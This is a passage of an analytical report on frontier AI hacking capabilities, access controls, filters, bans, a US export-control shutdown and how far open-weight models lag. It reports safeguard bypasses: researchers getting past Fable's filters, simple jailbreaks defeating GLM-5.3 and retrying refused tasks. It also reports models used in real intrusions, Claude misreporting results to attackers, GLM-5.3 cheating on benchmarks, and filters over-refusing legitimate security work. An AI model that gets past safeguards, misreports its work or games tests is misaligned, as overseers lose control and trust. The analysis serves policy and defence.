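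If a library contained such an error, the statement was false and could not be proved until somebody fixed the error. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors this way, including one in libexpat, a library for reading structured data. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the checking program verifies them so that people don't have to.

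People do need to read exactly what has been proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and a simplified model of a RISC-V computer. Most office computers have other processors and run a different compiled version of the same code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A proof about memory would not have caught the cross-site scripting flaws in Canvas, for example.

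No model, however capable, can find a memory error where a correct proof rules it out. The proofs therefore keep protecting the code they cover after other developers catch up, which restriction can't do. Ordinary patching doesn't give the same protection, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that today's models miss. People still have to install the repaired version.

### Who got access

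On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, bringing the total to around 200. The new organisations are in more than 15 countries, and some work in power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the healthcare members are hospitals or makers of hospital software, or whether any are small hospitals.

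Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting for that reach is sensible for the first few hundred members, but it excludes school districts and small hospitals almost by definition. Even Canvas, with 30 million active users, would fall short. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred members are at most 0.2% of that number. In October the company moved the members into a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

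Weak targets gain mainly through software they share with others. The dashboard lists repaired flaws in the Linux operating system, the office software LibreOffice and Joomla, which runs many small organisations' websites. It also lists repaired flaws in dnsmasq, which is common in home routers, and DHIS2, a health data system that many poorer countries use. A town government could not have found these flaws, but it can get the fixes free by updating its software. Kovacs describes another indirect route, a programme in which 11 companies bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems, such as those in factories and utilities.

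But better code would not have prevented most of the attacks on weak targets described so far, such as those that relied on guessed or stolen passwords. The attack on Canvas is the main exception, and Instructure could probably have found the software's flaws with a public model.

### How well the time was used

Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Selected organisations had exclusive access to this class of model for only nine weeks after the announcement. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Attackers could not freely use its hacking capabilities, so defenders kept some of their advantage for as long as the safeguards held and rival and open-weight models were less capable.

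Large software companies used the nine weeks well. They had staff and controlled their own code, and many could send updates straight to customers. The volunteers had released fewer than 100 patches by 22 May, with less than three weeks to go. Schools and town governments could do little except wait, and there is no evidence that they installed updates faster than before.

Withholding the model was still a reasonable decision. Most defenders lost little, since public models could already find plenty of flaws, and criminals were denied a much better tool for building attacks for a while. How many attacks this prevented is unknown. Epoch AI judges that general availability would probably have led to a big rise in successful attacks unless patching became much faster, which weak targets would have been the least able to manage.

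The money was less well matched to the problem. By May, Anthropic had recognised that checking and patching had become the bottleneck, and in June it promised to shift its support towards that work. But the original budget offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million for open-source security groups. The split is not quite as lopsided as it looks, because partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. But if the $4 million had gone directly to the 680 projects that received reports, each would have got less than $6,000 on average, which would not pay an experienced programmer for long.

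## Checking, banning and excluding users of AI models

Withholding Mythos Preview kept it from criminals, but also from nearly every school and small hospital. Once a company sells a model widely, it has to decide which users to restrict instead. It can check who users are before unlocking the riskier functions, or watch for misuse and ban those responsible. A government can also order the company to exclude a whole group of users, as the US did in June 2026.

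### Why filters block honest users

AI companies screen requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful cybersecurity work and can stop the main model from answering. Attackers sometimes find ways around these filters. To make that harder, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

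Most of the people a filter blocks are honest, because honest users are so much more common. Suppose a company receives a million security-related requests a day, and criminals send 1,000 of them. A filter that stops 99% of the criminal requests and wrongly stops 5% of the others will block 990 criminal requests and 49,950 legitimate ones. About 98% of the blocked requests come from honest users. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever criminals are a small minority.

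In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had suddenly begun blocking security researchers' work that it had allowed a few days before. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved as a verified user that afternoon. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). None of these reports gives the share of legitimate work that the filters stopped.

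A defender whose requests keep being refused can download an open-weight model and use it without a company screening the requests. If that model is weaker, the filter has made the defender's work harder without stopping an attacker. Nobody seems to have counted how many defenders have switched for this reason.

### OpenAI's programme

Identity checks are one way to solve this problem. If few criminals pass the check, the company can relax the filter for everyone who passes.

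OpenAI's version is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. An ordinary user who asked for code to demonstrate a published vulnerability got a refusal. A verified defender got the code, but needed GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for professionals whom companies hire to test their defences, to try it on a live system. The safeguards for verified defenders still blocked stealing passwords, spreading malware and attacking other people's systems.

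Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general models for defensive work such as investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research. OpenAI reviews each request and may ask about the applicant's organisation and its planned work. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Even organisations already in the Red tier need a further approval to use the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

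OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each model carries out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

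The figure for Blue overstates the problem for most defenders, because the test consisted of the riskiest kind of work, which most of them never need. It also shows that removing the outer filters changes little for such requests, since the model itself is trained to refuse them. Who can get help with this work therefore depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red. The 57.3% explains why researchers approved for the earlier model still complained of refusals.

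There is less evidence of what the admitted defenders have achieved. One early customer said the new model took less than a day to finish work that older models had not managed in weeks, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote. The best-documented result came from OpenAI's own researchers, who used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which Google has fixed.

### Anthropic's programme

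Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Handling incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
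| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. Red Team Access also requires proof of competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that approved users may still have requests refused.

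All three tiers include Mythos models. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Six months later, an individual researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply for access to a successor and hope for an answer within two days. A criminal with a clean record and a plausible story might pass the same check, but Defense Access does not cover writing attack tools, and Anthropic would have his name and his requests.

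In describing its tiers, neither company gives the number of people it admitted or turned away. The Specialized tier took in the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing and would have about 5,000 users if each member filled all 25 of its places. Without the rejection rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks stop many people or mostly slow them down.

### Who gets left out

An organisation that applies for Defense Access must confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication. From 15 December 2026, it will need a form that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, and will no longer be able to connect its software to Claude with a fixed, password-like key. The school district whose administrator reused a password could not truthfully confirm that it meets even the current requirement. The programme therefore excludes many of the organisations that most need help with security.

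The rule makes sense because an account with relaxed filters is worth stealing, and the novice who broke into 14 companies was already using stolen copies of Claude. OpenAI has required hardware keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September for similar reasons. The rule may also lead some applicants to harden their logins, which would probably protect them from more attacks than the model would.

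Small institutions often depend on outside firms. By default, the programme's approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that looks after 30 school districts needs a second approval for that service. It may give its customers only finished work that its staff have checked. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. Using such a firm may be the districts' most realistic route to a Mythos model, since only the firm has to apply.

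Other applicants may fail for reasons they cannot change. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists a country's legal environment among the factors, along with the risk that an organisation could be forced to hand over its access, so a well-run hospital could be refused because of its location. Connections may also help. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, which a town with one IT employee would struggle to do.

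One of the companies' two replies is to give users results instead of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the model works in the background and the user receives only a suggested patch or a security alert. Users who cannot give the model instructions are much less able to misuse it. This suits weak targets better than any of the verification tiers, provided they can afford the products and somebody acts on the alerts.

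The other response is to subsidise access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, ten times the amount Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. Credits don't provide staff, but OpenAI also includes guided training in its pilot with the Center for Internet Security.

### Bans after the fact

Most users never apply for verification, so companies also watch for misuse. The provider of a closed model can see the instructions and files a user sends, the commands the model runs and the user's account details. It cannot see what an attacker does with other tools, and it may not learn what happens to stolen data.

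In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The group got into a few of the targets. Claude sometimes hindered the group by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

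Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed affected organisations and the authorities. This was quick for espionage, where intruders can go unnoticed for months, but too late for the organisations the group had already entered. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its claims or search for the same intruders.

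The bans probably slowed this group down more than they stopped it. Claude was not officially available in China, so if the group worked from there, it had already got around one restriction.

Anthropic had published a criminal case involving weaker targets in August 2025. In about a month, one attacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped him break in, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand. Anthropic banned his accounts, built a filter for this kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities. It did not announce an arrest in either case.

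How much a ban achieves depends on how soon it comes and how long the attacker needs to start again. Suppose he attacks at a steady pace, the company bans him after $d$ weeks, and he needs $s$ weeks to find another account or model. If this keeps repeating,

$$\text{share of attacks prevented} = \frac{s}{d + s}$$

If the company bans an attacker after four weeks and he starts again a week later, it prevents 20% of his attacks. If it bans him after one week, it prevents half. The true share could be higher, because a company that has studied an attacker may recognise him sooner the second time. But it will be close to zero if he keeps several accounts ready.

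Even a late ban can help the victims if the AI company warns them. A small clinic may have no other way to learn that somebody has copied its records, and a warning gives it a chance to change passwords before the attacker returns. A company that refuses the first suspicious request learns less about the attack and may have nobody to warn.

### Privacy

A company can investigate misuse only if it keeps records of what users do. For Fable models, Anthropic therefore stores customers' data for 30 days by default. The verification programme also requires data to be kept, and by default people may review conversations that the automatic filters flag.

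This is a serious drawback for security work. A hospital investigating a break-in may have to give the model logs that contain patients' names. A testing firm's conversations amount to a list of its clients' weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into Anthropic's storage. The identity documents are also a risk, because a person can't change their face nearly as easily as a stolen password.

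An AI company that deleted all its records immediately could miss earlier misuse, like PowerSchool with its short-lived access logs, and would struggle to trace a group's other accounts. Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise, although it would not have covered all of a slow attack.

Anthropic's main answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records in storage the customer controls and monitors them there automatically. It was not yet generally available in early December, but Anthropic lets some customers go without retention in the meantime. These arrangements are for organisations, so an independent researcher on an ordinary subscription has to accept the retention or do without the programme.

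### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, with strong filters on Fable for the public and fewer on Mythos for a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order on AI, which set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show new models to the government before release. What followed was not voluntary:

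- On 12 June, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.
- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
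- On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It explains that the controls could also cover indirect use. An American company that had built Fable into its own software might have needed to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose requests reached the model. Checking thousands of professionals is feasible, but no company could have checked the whole public in one evening.

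The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The main reason, which later became fairly clear, was that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities, with working demonstration code for one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

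Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. The company tested several weaker models, including one of its smallest and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over flaws this narrow, no leading developer could release anything. It does think a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

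The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, but the claim is specific, and outsiders with access to the same models and the Amazon report could check it. If the claim is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them, at least as far as the reported weakness was concerned. The government could reply that one way past the filters suggests there are others. Attacks made possible by a more serious bypass could not be undone, whereas the government could restore access after three weeks.

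Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. He reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless programming requests than before, so honest users are still partly restricted.

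### Effects on attackers and defenders

No published evidence shows that attacks fell while the models were off. Fable had been on sale for three days, its filters were on, and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. The shutdown would therefore have made little difference to a criminal who needed help with a stolen password.

Prominent security professionals thought the order harmed defenders. According to Newswav's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban*, researchers and leaders from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia called it "dangerous" in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes this argument most fully. He says the US had limited time to repair software before China acquired a model like Mythos, and estimates that China's best models are three to eight months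 behind. He wants as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some attackers get them too.

The loss of time was modest. Fable was off for about 19 days, or 8% to 21% of a lead of three to eight months. Its absence hindered security work less than this suggests, because its filters already sent most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The few defenders with Mythos 5 lost the most, though they could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Foreign partners waited longest, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access.

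The damage to trust may last longer. Canada's prime minister reportedly warned other G7 leaders about depending on American models, and some European lawmakers called the US government's power to turn them off a "kill switch". A hospital group in an allied country has reason to hesitate before relying on a tool for its defences that the US can turn off in an evening. If it chooses a weaker tool or none, the order will have unintentionally reduced hardening abroad.

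### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Later in June the government took a gentler approach with OpenAI. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to give only approved partners access to GPT-5.6 at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan was for 20 partners and that the government was approving them one by one.

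OpenAI complied but said that the process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from defenders and others, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The limits ended in early July. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission, saying the company did not need any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

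The delay lasted nearly as long as the ban on Fable but caused much less disruption, because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. It also gave the government time to test the model and OpenAI time to change it. It is not publicly known whether the changes made attacks harder. But the method depends on a company agreeing to an informal request, and there is no published standard for what the government may ask or when the restriction has to end.

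### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the division from June. *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that any paying customer can use Fable, but in most applications a cybersecurity request that triggers the filters goes to the older Opus 4.8. Professionals can get Mythos through the verification programme. The export controls have ended, though Lutnick's conditions still apply.

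Preventing misuse now depends heavily on the filters, because the generally available models are only somewhat less capable than the restricted ones. In Anthropic's test of cyberattack scenarios, the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Anyone with a subscription can use Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, and an attacker who got past them would have most of the capability that verification is meant to restrict.

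On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Models already on sale stay available. Because the pause concerns general release, vetted defenders might still get the next model first, which would give them another head start like the one in April. The pause binds only Anthropic, so the length of that head start depends on when other developers release a comparable model.

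## Open-weight models and how long restrictions last

Any such head start ends once somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, because it then hardly matters who Anthropic or OpenAI allows to use its models. A restriction's value therefore depends on how many months the head start lasts.

### What a download removes

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, protected GLM-5.3 with one system that screened risky requests and another that monitored the model's work. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring happen outside the model, so anyone who runs a copy on their own machine can leave them out. Z.ai cannot see that person's requests or stop them by closing an account.

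The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but the holder can often remove them with a little further training. Even that may be unnecessary. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic published this research and competes with Z.ai, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar experiences with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

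The same features also help defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to an AI company, and no government can switch the model off at short notice.

### Why catching up gets cheaper

GLM-5.3 fits well with Toner's argument that a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that it kept the base model of GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and that all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's basic training. Post-training was enough to more than double GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and Z.ai reports that cyber capability grew faster than it expected.

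A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Ee and Kraprayoon consider unauthorized distillation by rivals extremely hard to prevent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why one Chinese model was weak at exploiting flaws. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for working attacks, which leaves little to copy. If so, the filters slow down rival developers as well as annoying security researchers.

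The capability also gets cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and would have paid about $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised price. In the comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

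### Measuring the lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the simplest formula. For an open-weight model that comes out on date $D$ with a score of $S$,

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

where $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least $S$. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months.

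AISI compares release dates in much the same way but uses its own hacking tests. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded novice and others for an expert with ten years' experience. It also ran the models ten times on the 32-step simulated company network on which it had tested Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which compares the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model with Anthropic's on three new simulated networks.

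| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights in November |

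Most of these figures are lower than the eight months that Ee and Kraprayoon took from past trends. AISI's own estimate for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, and in December it thought the gap had broadly held since the summer.

Evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they do, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's cyber capabilities to match those of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall capabilities to match those of one from December 2025.

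The formula also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60. The lag applies only on the day of release. If a new open-weight model comes out every four months, each one four months behind, then just before the next release the best model an attacker can download matches a closed model from eight months earlier.

### From benchmarks to real attacks

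Scores on public tests can overstate a model's ability, since developers may train for those tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks of various capabilities and finds that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Cheating can also inflate scores. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some of its correct answers, although the model also succeeded at multistage attacks in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

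These problems suggest that the real lag is longer than the measured one, but other differences suggest that it is shorter. Testers usually switch off the safeguards of closed models to measure their full capabilities, but a criminal has to get past them. An open-weight model that is six months behind and never refuses may already be more useful to a criminal. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

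A more realistic test involved the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, including upcoming security fixes, and anyone can study a fix to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this information and up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released in September and October. The model succeeded every time, for about $1,000 per version. A user who opened the attacker's web page would have lost files from their computer without doing anything else.

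The experiment cost over $100,000, mostly because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. No company that hosted GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work. An attacker who rents an open-weight model has an account that the host could close, but apparently none of these hosts were checking for misuse.

The result is awkward for programmes like Project Glasswing, because each flaw that defenders fix in open-source software gives attackers a clue they can use until the update arrives. Fixing many flaws at once therefore gives attackers many clues. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but that may still be too slow, since the fastest attack took 12 hours to build.

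### How long the Mythos buffer lasted

The adaptation buffer for Mythos Preview began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI caught up the same month with GPT-5.5. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and Epoch AI reports that sceptics pointed to their equal results on a range of benchmarks. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview pulled ahead, completing AISI's company network in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

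GPT-5.5 was a closed model, though, so OpenAI could still filter requests and ban users. The buffer against unrestricted use lasted until an open-weight model was as good. Three models are candidates:

| Open-weight model | Weights available | Time since 7 April | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | Under 4 months | Completed the company network in 1 of 10 attempts, against 3 for the first Mythos Preview |
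| GLM-5.3 | Around the end of August | Nearly 5 months | Level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, far behind at exploiting them |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 7 months | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three new networks |

Kimi K3 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting Chrome flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on the same 41 flaws on which Mythos Preview had run its own code 21 times, and Kimi K3 never managed to do so.

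GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". According to Z.ai figures reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On the Chrome exploitation benchmark, it scored only 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. If Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's announcement that the buffer had ended was therefore probably somewhat premature.

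The best estimate is about seven months, up to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. This estimate relies on a comparison with Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, and the test networks differed from those Mythos Preview attacked in April. Similar performance at attacking networks also does not prove similar performance at exploiting browsers. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, but neither it nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42. One of the three networks followed basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods turned off, so it represented a well-run small office better than the earlier simulation did.

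### What weaker models could already do

Even if the best model has a seven-month buffer, attackers can use weaker models in the meantime. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task. Criminals could gain more from a weaker model that they run privately and that helps a little with everything, for example by managing teams of hacking agents. This argument is persuasive for weak targets. The FortiGate attacker got into 600 firewalls before Mythos Preview came out, and an attacker doesn't need to know how to exploit a browser to use a school's stolen password.

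Combinations of models can also find many flaws. Axios reported in the summer that the security company AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in cURL, while Mythos Preview had found one. AISLE's system combines several closed models with open-weight models trained on the company's own security knowledge. AISLE says this costs a fraction of what it would cost to have one leading model search everything.

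The cURL count is good evidence that defenders can find flaws without Mythos Preview, but it doesn't fairly compare how good AISLE and Mythos Preview are at finding them, because it doesn't show how long each spent on cURL or how serious the flaws were. More importantly, it doesn't cover turning flaws into working attacks, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. Anthropic reports that, working from 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight attacks that ran code on the victim's machine, more than the company's public models could build with their safeguards off. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore have hindered attackers even if AISLE was better at finding flaws.

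In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included the PHP flaws for which CISA set urgent deadlines. The timing fits the arrival of GLM-5.3, but the number of disclosures doesn't show which models found the flaws or how many of the people searching were defenders.

### Seven months against the pace of hardening

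On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined others in publishing an open letter that warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports more than 100 signatories and lists hospitals among the possible victims. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 two weeks earlier and was about to release its weights. Several signatories sell the AI tools that defenders would need, so the warning suits their business, but AISI, which has no products to sell, had also described the window as short.

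Seven months, or roughly 210 days, is only a third of the median repair time of 621 days for flaws outside CISA's catalog. Replacing home devices takes even longer. If each one lasts six years, owners replace about 10% of them in seven months. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that some other hardware stays in use for decades, so they want defenders to have time to prepare workarounds before attackers find the flaws.

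Other measures fit easily into seven months. A district can take a management page off the internet in an afternoon and add a second login step for its administrators within a term. The buffer is therefore long enough for some of the most useful hardening, if the work starts as soon as the buffer begins.

### Proposals to make the buffer longer

Developers could delay releasing weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving only selected security partners access at first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. The delay was only two weeks, which is enough to fix a few important programs but not to get the fixes installed. A one-year delay would have stretched the Mythos buffer to about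 19 months, close to the median repair time, so about half of the flaws would still have been open.

A long delay works only if every leading developer observes it, because the first to publish ends the buffer for everyone. A company that waits loses users to one that doesn't. The American rules would not help much, even in the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) explains that the voluntary government tests under June's executive order last only 30 days. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that the resulting framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models.

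The argument against delay is also serious. Z.ai says that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just the customers of a few companies. Chatham House worries that most countries outside the US could come to depend on American firms for their security. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the better argument for weak targets, because a small hospital doesn't have engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, as Hugging Face does.

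If a thief copied a closed model's weights and published them, the buffer would end overnight. Better protection of weights would prevent this, and it is worth doing in any case because it takes nothing away from honest users. But it wouldn't stop developers from publishing models they trained themselves, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done. It also wouldn't stop distillation, which needs only the answers that a closed model's developer already sells.

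Chip controls aim to limit that training. Pukar Hamal of the security company SecurityPal AI told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The US has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times, and AISI's estimate of the lag still fell between 2025 and the summer of 2026. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the lag might have been shorter without them. But controls hinder a company most when it needs a huge new training run, and Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without a new base model. Controls also don't stop an attacker from running already-public weights on rented chips in almost any country.

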